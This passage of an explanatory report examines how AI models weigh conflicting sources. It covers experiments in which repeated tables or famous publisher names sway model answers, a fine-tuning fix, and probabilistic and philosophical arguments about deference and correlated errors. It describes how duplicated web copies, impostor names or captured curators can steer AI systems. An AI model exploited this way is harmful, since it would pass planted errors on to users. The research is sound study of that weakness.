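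All 13 models switched from the government's table to a social media user's when the researchers showed the government's table once and the user's twice. The models responded to the number of copies and hardly at all to the number of people behind them. The average shift was 30 points when both copies came from one user and 34 when they came from two. When the table appeared only once, with both users named above it, the shift was just 6 points and the models stayed with the government.

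This is a serious weakness, because a second copy from the same person adds no evidence. A web search could return the same story from several of the Pravda network's sites. Even an approved list of publishers would not help if they had all copied one mistaken report.

Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to imitate the original. The training minimised

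L = 0.2 · KL(T(U) ‖ S(U)) + 0.8 · KL(T(U) ‖ S(R))

T is the original model and S is the copy. U is a prompt without repetition, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary answers close to the original's. The second penalises the copy when repetition changes its answer.

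This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government agency's claim conflicted with one that had no source, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The cut was 78.3% when the conflicting claim came from social media accounts. The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, so the model had learned something general about repetition.

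Nobody has shown that the method works on larger models or on realistic documents. The researchers acknowledge that they could have solved the problem in their experiment by deleting the duplicate table, but copies on the web are often reworded and harder to detect. The training also preserves whatever ranking the model already had, so it helps only if that ranking is sound.

### Familiar names

When publishers are real, a model also draws on what it has learned about their reputations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small, on choices between news articles, research papers and online shops. In one experiment, a model acted as a news editor. For each of 3,855 events, it received a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article from the news aggregator AllSides, and had to choose the one with the best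 journalistic standards.

When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices largely followed the names. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and also picked right-leaning articles that carried those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Names affected the smallest models less, consistent with the general finding that larger models had stronger preferences.

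Where models had strong preferences, they ranked sources similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because the models were trained on much of the same web text. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than it seems.

Some of these preferences are sensible. The models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical topics and 19% of the time for computer vision. Others depend on superficial details. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle. The researchers warn that an impostor could exploit this reliance on names.

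This experiment shows that a famous name can outweigh an article's content when a model chooses the better article. It does not show how often a famous name would make a model repeat an error, because choosing an article is different from believing a false claim.

A follow-up, *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026), found the same in agents that run their own web searches. The researchers gave twelve models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. A separate model, which could not see where the results came from, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All twelve agents favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

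The next comparison covered pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. The agent picked the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site the agent tended to avoid. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both results came from neutral sites.

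Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because a buyer can infer useful things from a site's name that aren't in the search result, such as how reliable its deliveries are. The sites' offers may also have differed in ways the judge missed. To rule out such differences, the researchers kept the text of each result and changed only the site's name. In shopping, the preferred name raised the chance of selection by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers.

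### How training creates trust in a label

Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise. They invented pairs of online shops and trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request. Models trained on examples where the better product came from the first shop 80% of the time went on to choose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products were equally good. Models trained with the first shop offering the better product only 20% of the time chose it 25% to 29% of the time. Models trained on an even split showed no preference.

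The training rewarded the models only for choosing the better product. But the shop's name was a useful clue, and the models kept using it after it stopped being useful. A model trained with an encyclopedia that is nearly always right would likewise get little practice at spotting the encyclopedia's errors, which may help explain why Zhou and colleagues' search agents did poorly.

The same mechanism suggests that training could weaken a model's preference for one source. All three models initially favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress, choosing it 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. Training them on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time reduced this to 50% to 52%. The equivalent for factual sources would be to train on examples in which the trusted source is sometimes wrong, but none of these studies tested that.

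Prompts worked only when they gave the model something other than the shop's name to judge by. Agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by assuming it was cheap when the listing gave no price. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points. Stating that the shop had no bearing on the price had almost no effect, while stating that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that an instruction to be unbiased failed, but an instruction to look for a low price raised one model's choice of the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%.

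### From the experiments to deployed systems

The flip rates of 45% to 88% do not estimate how often an AI assistant repeats its source's mistakes, because every misleading note was wrong by design and the prompt offered the wrong answer as one of two options. When Kumar and Chopra moved the endorsement from a note into a retrieved document, the rate at which Qwen3.5 followed it fell from 85% to 41%, and the rate for GPT-OSS fell from 98% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues' figure of about 10% is probably closer to what the leading commercial models do with an ordinary document. But a developer who builds an assistant on a curated source may well describe that source as authoritative in the standing instructions, much as the note did, and the "Strict" prompt in Zhou and colleagues' test made every system adopt more errors.

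Using invented sources is a smaller problem. It isolates the effect of a label, and the experiments with real publishers and shops also found that labels matter.

The experiments by Schuster and colleagues and by Kumar and Chopra limited how models could answer, so they measure whether a model repeats an error but cannot show whether it would have pointed out the conflict if free to do so. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely used it, although they had no way of knowing which table was right. But four of the larger models gave it a probability of 40% to 56%, so the original design had pushed them into choices they would often have avoided. Kumar and Chopra asked for one short sentence, which left little room to mention a disagreement.

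Most of the models were also small, and none was among the strongest available today. Larger models may not avoid the problem, since they had stronger preferences in Khan and colleagues' study. In Song and colleagues' study, newer versions of Qwen and Llama had stronger preferences than their predecessors. Gemini-3.1-Pro is the best evidence that a capable model can resist a misleading source, but it is one model in one experiment.

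### When is it right to follow the source?

A model with no independent knowledge of an answer usually has no better option than to rely on its source. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a fictional item and allowed it to abstain. When a record in the prompt gave a false code, the model adopted it in 57 of 60 trials in one format and all 60 in another. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the record was wrong, and Bronder points out that following it may have been competent work.

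When the model does know something, whether deferring helps depends on how much it knows and how often the source is right. The small DeepSeek model gained 38 points when the physician was right and lost 36 when the physician was wrong, so it would benefit from following physicians who are right even a little under half the time. GPT-5.4 already answered 92% of Kumar and Chopra's questions correctly, so a correct note could add at most 8 points, while a wrong one lowered its accuracy by about 41. The notes would have to be right at least 84% of the time for it to break even. A good reference work may well be that reliable, in which case deferring to it raises accuracy overall, even though the model will repeat many of its mistakes.

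A model would do better still if it deferred to its trusted source where its own knowledge was weak and objected where its knowledge was strong. A fixed ranking of sources cannot achieve this. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that institutions can be captured and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official account. A model that always ranks government first will side with a ministry even when the ministry is lying about its own conduct.

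Warning labels meant to prompt more caution did not work well in Bronder's test. Marking a record as "unchecked", along with other details about its origin, barely changed the number of false codes, which appeared in 15 of 24 trials with the label and 14 without it. It also made the model reject good records. Claude gave the correct code in 3 of 12 trials with the label and 11 of 12 without it.

Giving the model a way to check worked much better. In a separate run with a verification tool, Claude used the tool in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code. The tool was free and always right, which few real sources are. An assistant that can read only one archive can catch the archive's errors only by using what it learned in training.

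## When should a reasoner trust one source over several?

Philosophers disagree about whether people should check an expert's claims against their own knowledge. Some hold that a person who has found an authority should set their own reasons aside. Others hold that an authority's word is strong evidence to be weighed along with everything else the person knows. Probability theory settles part of the dispute by showing how many independent dissenters it takes to outweigh a source of known accuracy.

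### An authority's word as a replacement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the preemption view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in a 2012 book. She holds that an authority's word gives a person a reason that replaces the reasons they already had. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law still knows about being late and the price of a ticket, but does not consider either when deciding whether to stop.

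The authority need not be a person. Zagzebski also counts thermometers and GPS systems, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, so her view extends easily to a reference work. She thinks deferring is justified by a person's own careful judgment that they will do better by believing the authority than by working things out alone. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) defends this starting point against critics. She argues that since nobody can get outside their own mind, people can only trust that their faculties are generally reliable and use them as well as they can.

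The main argument for preemption, which Lackey calls the Track Record Argument, comes from Raz. Suppose an authority is right more often than a reader, who forms an opinion first and then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. The reader becomes as accurate as the authority in cases where the extra weight changes the reader's mind, but stays as inaccurate as before in the rest. The reader can match the authority's record only by deferring every time.

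Suppose an authority is right on 95% of yes/no questions and a reader, judging independently, is right on 80%. They will disagree on 23 questions in 100, and the authority will be right on 19 of those. A reader who deferred in a random half of the disagreements would be right 87.5% of the time overall, compared with 95% for a reader who always deferred.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people did worse than rats. If a light flashes green 75% of the time, people tend to predict green about 75% of the time, while rats always choose the more common colour. The rats are right 75% of the time and the people only 62.5%.

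### Four thousand pills an hour

Lackey's central objection is that preemption leaves no way to detect an authority's gross error. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and the pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men. The claim is absurd in light of everything else she knows about men and women. But if the pastor's word replaces all her other reasons, she cannot use that knowledge to reject it.

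Zagzebski anticipated a similar objection, using the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replied that the patient may conclude that the doctor is no authority, because the patient trusts the belief that this is too many pills more than the belief that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey answers that comparing the two beliefs is just weighing evidence, which preemption was supposed to rule out. Zagzebski's reply also does not help people who go on trusting the authority. In a closed community, where everyone's background beliefs come from the same teachers, an outrageous claim may not seem suspicious.

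Lackey also argues against the Track Record Argument. A person could follow an authority every time because its word always outweighed their other reasons, and they would get the same record without replacing those reasons. They could do better by following the authority except when they were certain it was wrong. Replacement has another drawback, but only if the authority is later discredited. Someone who has ignored all other evidence for years would then have nothing else to rely on.

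Lackey would treat experts as advisers rather than as authorities. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides and reach their own verdict. Disagreement between the experts helps them by giving them more evidence. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) disputes this model and defends a version of the authority view meant to avoid Lackey's criticisms.

### What a layperson may still use

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the most detailed reply. He agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's answer about the pills fails, because a reason that preemption has removed no longer counts, however strong it feels. For example, if a trustworthy colleague says that a red lamp is lighting some objects, how vividly red the objects look is no evidence that the colleague is wrong.

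But Grundmann defends preemption on other grounds. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had such experience too and took it into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the judgment of someone who has already weighed it better than she can.

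Grundmann limits this argument to cases where Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacks, that he is relying on considerations from outside physics, or that the evidence reasonably supports more than one answer. Even then, his judgment replaces only her reasons within physics. She can still use logic, knowledge from other fields, and what she knows about the opinions of other experts.

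The last of these deals with most versions of the 4,000-pill case. If doctors gave such prescriptions, the patient would have heard of them, so this doctor's view must be unusual. Grundmann concedes that a patient in an isolated community, with no access to other medical opinions, might have no reason to refuse. He adds that when the stakes are this high, a patient might need to ask another doctor before acting.

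This is a large concession when the authority is a curated archive, because an assistant that can use only the archive is almost as isolated as that patient. So even this defence of preemption requires access to other sources, at least for catching errors.

Grundmann's case against relying on one's own sense of the absurd is stronger. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a prize lies behind one of three doors. A player picks one, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the player's chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet Grundmann cites studies in which about 85% of people did not switch. They would find a mathematician's advice to switch plainly wrong. Lackey's rule of following the authority except when certain it is mistaken helps only if certainty is a reliable guide, which it is not in this case.

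The timing of that certainty also matters. In the experiment by Mammen and colleagues, a small DeepSeek model became more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. A model that assesses its confidence only after consulting its source may therefore learn little from the assessment. Raz's reader, who formed an opinion beforehand, could at least compare it with the source's.

Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, defends deference to experts against ten common objections. Much of the remaining debate depends on whether the expert has already taken account of what the layperson knows. If the expert has, adding that knowledge counts it twice. Otherwise, ignoring it loses information. *To preempt or not to preempt* concludes that neither always adding one's reasons to an authority's nor always replacing them is a sound general policy. Similarly,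 a language model that learned a fact from Wikipedia and then finds it there still has only one source for it.

### Counting independent sources

Other sources can supply evidence that an authority has not considered. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result on how much they add in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a yes/no question with a correct answer, which a group decides by majority vote. It assumes that every member has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number n of members, the probability that the majority is right is

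P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where k is the number of members who are right, the sum runs from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Condorcet's conclusion was that this probability rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

Suppose an assistant can either ask one curator who is right 95% of the time or take the majority answer from several independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. With five sources, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, slightly less often than the curator. Adding two more sources raises this to 96.7%, which makes the majority more reliable than the curator.

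| Number of 80% sources | Majority right, all independent | Majority right, all copying one of their number on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 96.2% |

In the last column, the sources are no longer independent on a tenth of the questions. They all repeat what one of them says, so the majority is only as accurate as that one source. For seven sources, overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 96.7% + 0.1 × 80% = 95.0%, so even this small amount of copying removes their advantage over the curator.

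Nine sources would still be more accurate than the curator, but each additional source helps less. If sources copy on 10% of questions, no number of them can exceed 98% accuracy. If they copied on a quarter of questions, the limit would be 95%, and they could never be more accurate than the curator.

The theorem also implies that if each member is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. A thousand ordinary people voting on whether to switch doors in the Monty Hall puzzle would almost certainly get it wrong, and one mathematician would be a better guide than all of them.

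### Weighing unequal sources

A majority vote wastes information when some sources are better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best rule for independent sources when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each source gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the greater total weight wins. The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds that the source is right. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of independent sources multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A source that is right half the time has odds of 1 and a weight of zero, so its answer should make no difference.

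With natural logarithms, a curator that is right 95% of the time has a weight of log 19, or 2.94, and each source that is right 80% of the time has a weight of log 4, or 1.39. Two sources that disagree with the curator have a combined weight of 2.77, slightly less than the curator's. Three have 4.16 and should overrule the curator if they all give the same answer and no other source supports the curator's. The odds that the curator is right are then 19 to 64, a probability of about 23%.

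| 80% sources contradicting the curator | Chance that the curator is right |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 7% |

A reasoner should let one source decide alone only when its weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. Shapley and Grofman illustrate this with three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best policy is always to follow the third person. But if the first improves from 55% to 65%, the first two together can outweigh the third, and simple majority vote becomes the best policy.

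The weights also show that an assistant often doesn't have to choose between the curator and the crowd. If it follows the curator unless three independent 80% sources all contradict the curator, it will be right 96.8% of the time. That is slightly more often than the majority of seven such sources, and it requires consulting only four. The assistant will still give the curator's answer in most cases. Weak sources can also help. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. If the best two decide when they agree, and the other three break ties, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

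Grundmann uses similar reasoning to limit preemption. He imagines an expert at mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. He argues that if all the laypeople independently reach the same result, it outweighs the expert's. If each layperson were right 51% of the time, 55 of them would be enough.

### Improbable claims and open questions

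The figures so far assume that yes and no are equally likely before any source answers. When they aren't, the reasoner adds the logarithm of the starting odds to the total, and the sources keep the same weights. A claim with a 1% chance of being true rises to only about 16% when the 95%-accurate curator endorses it, so the reasoner should still reject it. If a second, independent source of the same quality agrees, the chance rises to about 78%.

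A reasoner who weighs evidence can in this way catch an authority's gross error, which Lackey thought preemption could not allow. But whether the starting figure of 1% belongs in the calculation depends on its source. It does if it comes from another field or from observations the physicist has not seen. If it comes from a layperson's hunch about physics, Grundmann's objection applies again, because the physicist has probably considered the reasons behind the hunch.

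Agreement among dissenting sources is stronger evidence when a question has more than two possible answers, as many questions put to an assistant do. Suppose a question has one right answer and ten wrong ones, all equally likely beforehand, and that a source that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. Two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would rarely make the same mistake. If both contradict the curator, which is right 95% of the time, and give the same answer, that answer has about an 89% chance of being right, compared with 46% on a yes/no question. Real errors are less evenly spread, since popular misconceptions lead many people to the same wrong answer.

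### Accuracy that nobody knows

The rule requires knowing each source's accuracy, which nobody does in practice. A small difference in accuracy can change the decision. If the curator were right 94% of the time instead of 95%, two dissenters would be enough to overturn its answer. Estimating its accuracy to within one percentage point would require checking about 1,800 of its answers.

Mistakes this small do little harm, because near the tipping point the two answers are almost equally likely to be right. Overestimating a source by a wide margin is much worse. A reasoner who believes a source is 99% accurate will follow it against three unanimous 80% sources. If the source is really only 80% accurate, it has about a 6% chance of being right when the other three all disagree with it.

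Checking answers also requires some other way of knowing which are correct. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check that is not itself in dispute. We can check weather forecasts this way every day, but not answers to moral questions. When no such check exists, Lackey suggests judging advisers on how clearly they explain things and how open they are to other views. This may work for people, but a language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong, so clear explanation is a poor sign of its accuracy.

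An average can also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose a source is right 98% of the time on nine-tenths of its questions and 68% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but in its weak subjects its weight is only 0.75, so a single source that is right 80% of the time should overrule it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes a similar point about people, who may be right more than half the time overall but less than half the time on a particular kind of problem. The clinical reference in the Google study was a good guide for patients in one region and worse than nothing for those in another. A single reliability score for a publisher, like those in Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's ranking scheme, cannot show such differences.

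### Copies that look like witnesses

Copying is hard to allow for because it often leaves no trace. Suppose seven outlets contradict the curator. If they are independent and each is 80% reliable, their combined weight is 9.70, more than three times the curator's. If all seven reprinted one agency's report, their combined weight is only 1.39, and the reasoner should side with the curator. A system that counts documents will treat the two cases alike, and the open models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues responded to repetition this way.

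Shapley and Grofman propose grouping sources that tend to err together into blocs, estimating each bloc's overall accuracy, and then weighting each bloc as a single source. They expect this to work well even if the blocs are slightly correlated. If five of the seven outlets reprinted the agency and the other two did their own reporting, the outlets would form three blocs with a total weight of 4.16, and the reasoner should believe them over the curator. The difficulty is deciding which sources belong in the same bloc.

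Sources can also err together without copying. Seven reporters who never speak to one another may all interview the same lying official. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that such common causes are everywhere and create a dilemma for Condorcet's jury theorem. One can restore independence by considering only the cases in which the official lies, since any remaining errors are then each reporter's own. But in those cases each reporter is probably wrong more often than right, so consulting more reporters makes the majority less reliable. The entry therefore rejects the claim that very large groups become infallible, but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

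### A curator who errs on purpose

The calculations above treat a source's mistakes as accidents, but a captured curator chooses which questions to answer wrongly. Suppose a reference site answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, and that all 50 errors fall among the 60 questions about its owner's business. On those 60, it is right one time in six and has a weight of −1.61. A reader who knew this should treat each of those answers as evidence for the opposite answer, while one who knew only the site's overall accuracy of 95% would give it a weight of 2.94.

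An ordinary audit would not reveal the problem. In a random sample of 100 answers, about six would concern the owner's business and about five of those would be wrong, so the auditor would correctly report that the site was 95% accurate. The owner may even keep the answers on other subjects accurate on purpose, since a good record persuades readers to defer. The Track Record Argument does not protect these readers, because it relies on the same overall record.

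Lackey later raised this kind of objection to both the original and revised versions of preemption in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. If a victim's own reasons don't count against an expert's word, a malicious expert can exploit that. Hexsel replies that a more limited version, which allows people to disagree with an authority in certain cases, does not leave them vulnerable to predatory experts.

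Grundmann's version also allows evidence of bribery or misinformation to defeat an expert's authority, provided the evidence is independent of the reasons the expert's word has replaced. Someone who knows nothing about a drug can still learn that its manufacturer owns the site recommending it. That gives them a reason to compare what the site says about the drug with what sources the manufacturer doesn't own say, instead of relying on the site's general record. The site could be accurate on most topics and still lie about the drug, where the manufacturer would profit from it.

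## What happens when many AI systems rely on the same source?

Comparing two sources reveals a mistake only when they disagree. Suppose two reference works each answer 5% of yes/no questions wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

of questions. If one of them is wrong, the other is right 95% of the time and contradicts it. A person who compares the two and investigates every disagreement will therefore find 95% of the mistakes in either work. Out of 1,000 questions, that means looking into 95 instead of checking all 1,000.

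Suppose two AI assistants copy their answers from the same reference work, which is right 95% of the time. They never disagree, so comparing their answers exposes none of the errors.

Most pairs of systems would fall somewhere in between. In the table below, two systems copy one source on some share of questions and answer the rest independently.

| Questions on which both copy one source | Questions on which they disagree | Share of either system's errors exposed | Chance of error when they agree |
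|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 85.5% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 47.5% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The last column matters to anyone who asks a second assistant to confirm the first one's answer. If the two are independent, their agreement cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to 0.3%. If they share a source, the user sees the same agreement on the screen, but the chance of a wrong answer is still 5%, about eighteen times as high as with independent assistants.

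Using models from different companies offers only limited protection. Comparing their answers would catch cases where two models misread the same article in different ways, but not an error in the article itself. Khan and colleagues found that models also tend to favour the same publishers, so even two assistants with access to the whole web may read the same pages.

### Answers that follow other answers

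Systems can also lose their independence by reading one another's answers. Zollman's survey of research on how beliefs spread, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), illustrates this with a bag of mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing three marbles and, having heard all the earlier guesses, announcing which colour they think is more common.

Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with the fourth person's draw, that makes either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so the fourth person says red. The second person may also have drawn two blues and one red and reasoned the same way, and the third would have said red whatever they drew. Everyone later in the line then says red too. The group can settle on the wrong colour even when the marbles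 they drew, taken together, pointed to the right one.

Everyone in this example reasons sensibly. In experiments, groups largely behave as the theory predicts, although some people ignore the others and rely on their own marbles. Their choices give useful information to those behind them. People also give too much weight to the later announcements, which carry little new evidence. An assistant that reads ten articles, each based on another assistant's answer, is in much the same position as the last person in line.

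### Why everyone picks the same source

Developers could avoid correlated errors by choosing different sources, but each has a reason to choose the most accurate one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed how such choices can leave everyone worse off, even if the shared source never fails in any unusual way.

"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" describes two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm has its own evaluator, it gets the evaluator's first choice, unless the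 other firm has already hired that person.

The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings put different people first, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the runner-up in that ranking. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off when both use it than when neither does. Each firm still does better by using it, whatever the other firm does.

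The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a human. Let U(H) be the expected value of the first firm's hire when that firm uses a human. Let U(AH) be the value of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second a human, and U(HH) its value when both used humans. The expected totals for the two firms are

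both use the algorithm: U(H) + U(AH)

both use humans: U(H) + U(HH)

The second total is larger because a rival that uses a human evaluator is a weaker competitor. If the algorithm is made slightly more accurate, each firm has a definite reason to adopt it, but the gap remains.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. It was about 4% in one example with three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected hire was worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. Sharing a ranking makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors, and under another it can be better than using independent rankings of equal accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed cases in which the shared algorithm turns a total benefit into a total loss, because a bad hire can cost more than they produce.

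*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the damage can be limited. If no candidate has a negative value, and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, firms that each choose the best source for themselves will together get at least half of the best achievable total. This holds for any number of firms and sources, and the researchers call it "rather reassuring". But if sources can violate the ranking condition without restriction, the loss has no limit. A captured source may violate it on exactly the subjects its owner cares about.

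Hiring differs from looking up facts because only one firm can hire a given person, while any number of patients can use the same correct dose. The theorem applies more directly to choices among scarce or untested options, such as which leads a newsroom follows or which hypotheses a laboratory tests.

A similar conflict arises over finding factual errors. Suppose two developers can each use a source that is right 95% of the time or an independent one that is right 90% of the time. If both choose the better source, comparing their assistants reveals no errors. If one chooses the weaker source, its users initially get twice as many wrong answers, but the assistants now disagree on 14% of questions. These disagreements reveal 90% of the better source's errors and 95% of the weaker one's. If somebody investigates and corrects them all, both assistants will be wrong on only 0.5% of questions.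 Everyone benefits from the corrections, but only the developer with the weaker source has to start with a less accurate assistant, so few companies are likely to volunteer.

### Can sharing less information help?

Philosophers of science have studied a related problem, in which a community abandons a good idea because everyone reacts to the same discouraging results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who think it is probably better test it. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, which has a 16% chance in this example. If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. These are all below 50%, so nobody tests the new treatment again. They never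 discover their mistake, because more work on the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one.

If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have estimated about 56% and run another test, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In each round, every researcher used the treatment they thought better, then updated their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they were connected to. He compared a ring, where each researcher sees two neighbours' results, with a wheel, where one researcher is also connected to everyone, and a complete network, where everyone sees all the results. Across 10,000 runs of each, the ring found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often. The complete network was much faster because good results spread through it as quickly as bad ones.

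The wheel is the closest of these to a world in which every system reads one source. Zollman took the idea from the economists Bala and Goyal, who had studied an infinitely long line of people, each seeing only their neighbours. Under mild assumptions about people's initial beliefs, such a line is certain to find the better option. If everyone can also see a small "royal family", that certainty disappears, because a run of bad luck in the family misleads the whole population. But Zollman's wheel did better than the complete network, which has no central figure, so he blamed the number of connections rather than the central position.

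*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of sharing less usually disappeared. In the original setting, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, so telling them apart was extremely hard. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5%.

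Larger communities also gained little from limiting communication. With the original 50.1% success rate, 100 researchers in a complete network found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, and 100 in a ring found it 100% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data and a small difference between the options.

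Even then, they see better remedies than hiding data. Some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse, or the community can demand more evidence before it settles a question. They also cite Holman and Bruner, who added biased agents that try to persuade the others. Well-connected communities did better in that model, which suggests that isolation is a poor defence against a captured source.

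In a 2025 survey, Zollman argues that diversity of opinion or behaviour helps with hard problems, though it matters little for easy ones. Laboratory experiments support this. When people search for good solutions together, limiting what they see sometimes improves the group's results. Zollman adds that limiting communication slows agreement and can polarise a community.

These models fit AI agents that run experiments better than assistants that look up facts, because each researcher in the models produces new evidence. Their lesson for assistants is that alternatives are worth keeping in use. Developers can keep them in use by having some systems consult other sources, without having to stop systems from seeing one another's results.

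### Measuring the diversity of answers

Whether AI systems narrow what people read is an empirical question. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (first posted October 2025, since revised), Wright, Masud and colleagues measured epistemic diversity, the range of distinct claims about the world in a set of answers.

The researchers tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT), released between late 2022 and 2025. They chose 155 topics, 30 of them general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and 125 about people and events from 12 countries. For each topic they used 200 differently worded requests, such as asking for an essay. This produced 1.7 million answers, which another model broke into 70 million claims.

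The researchers then grouped claims that meant the same thing. Ordinary measures of text similarity are unreliable for this. For example, the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory scores 0.94 for similarity with the claim that he is not, although the two contradict each other. Their software therefore grouped claims only when each implied the other. Even so, about 14% of the ungrouped claims they checked belonged in an existing group.

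To turn the groups into a number, they used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat:

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is a distinct claim's share of all claims, and the sum runs over the distinct claims. The expression in brackets is the entropy, which Mammen and colleagues used to measure a model's confidence. If a set of answers contains four equally common claims, D is 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, D falls to about 2.6. A score of 2,000 means twice the diversity of a score of 1,000.

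Collecting more text uncovers more rare claims, so comparing the raw samples would favour the system with the most complete one. To prevent this, Wright and colleagues estimated how completely each sample covered the claims its system could produce, and cut the samples down to the same level of completeness.

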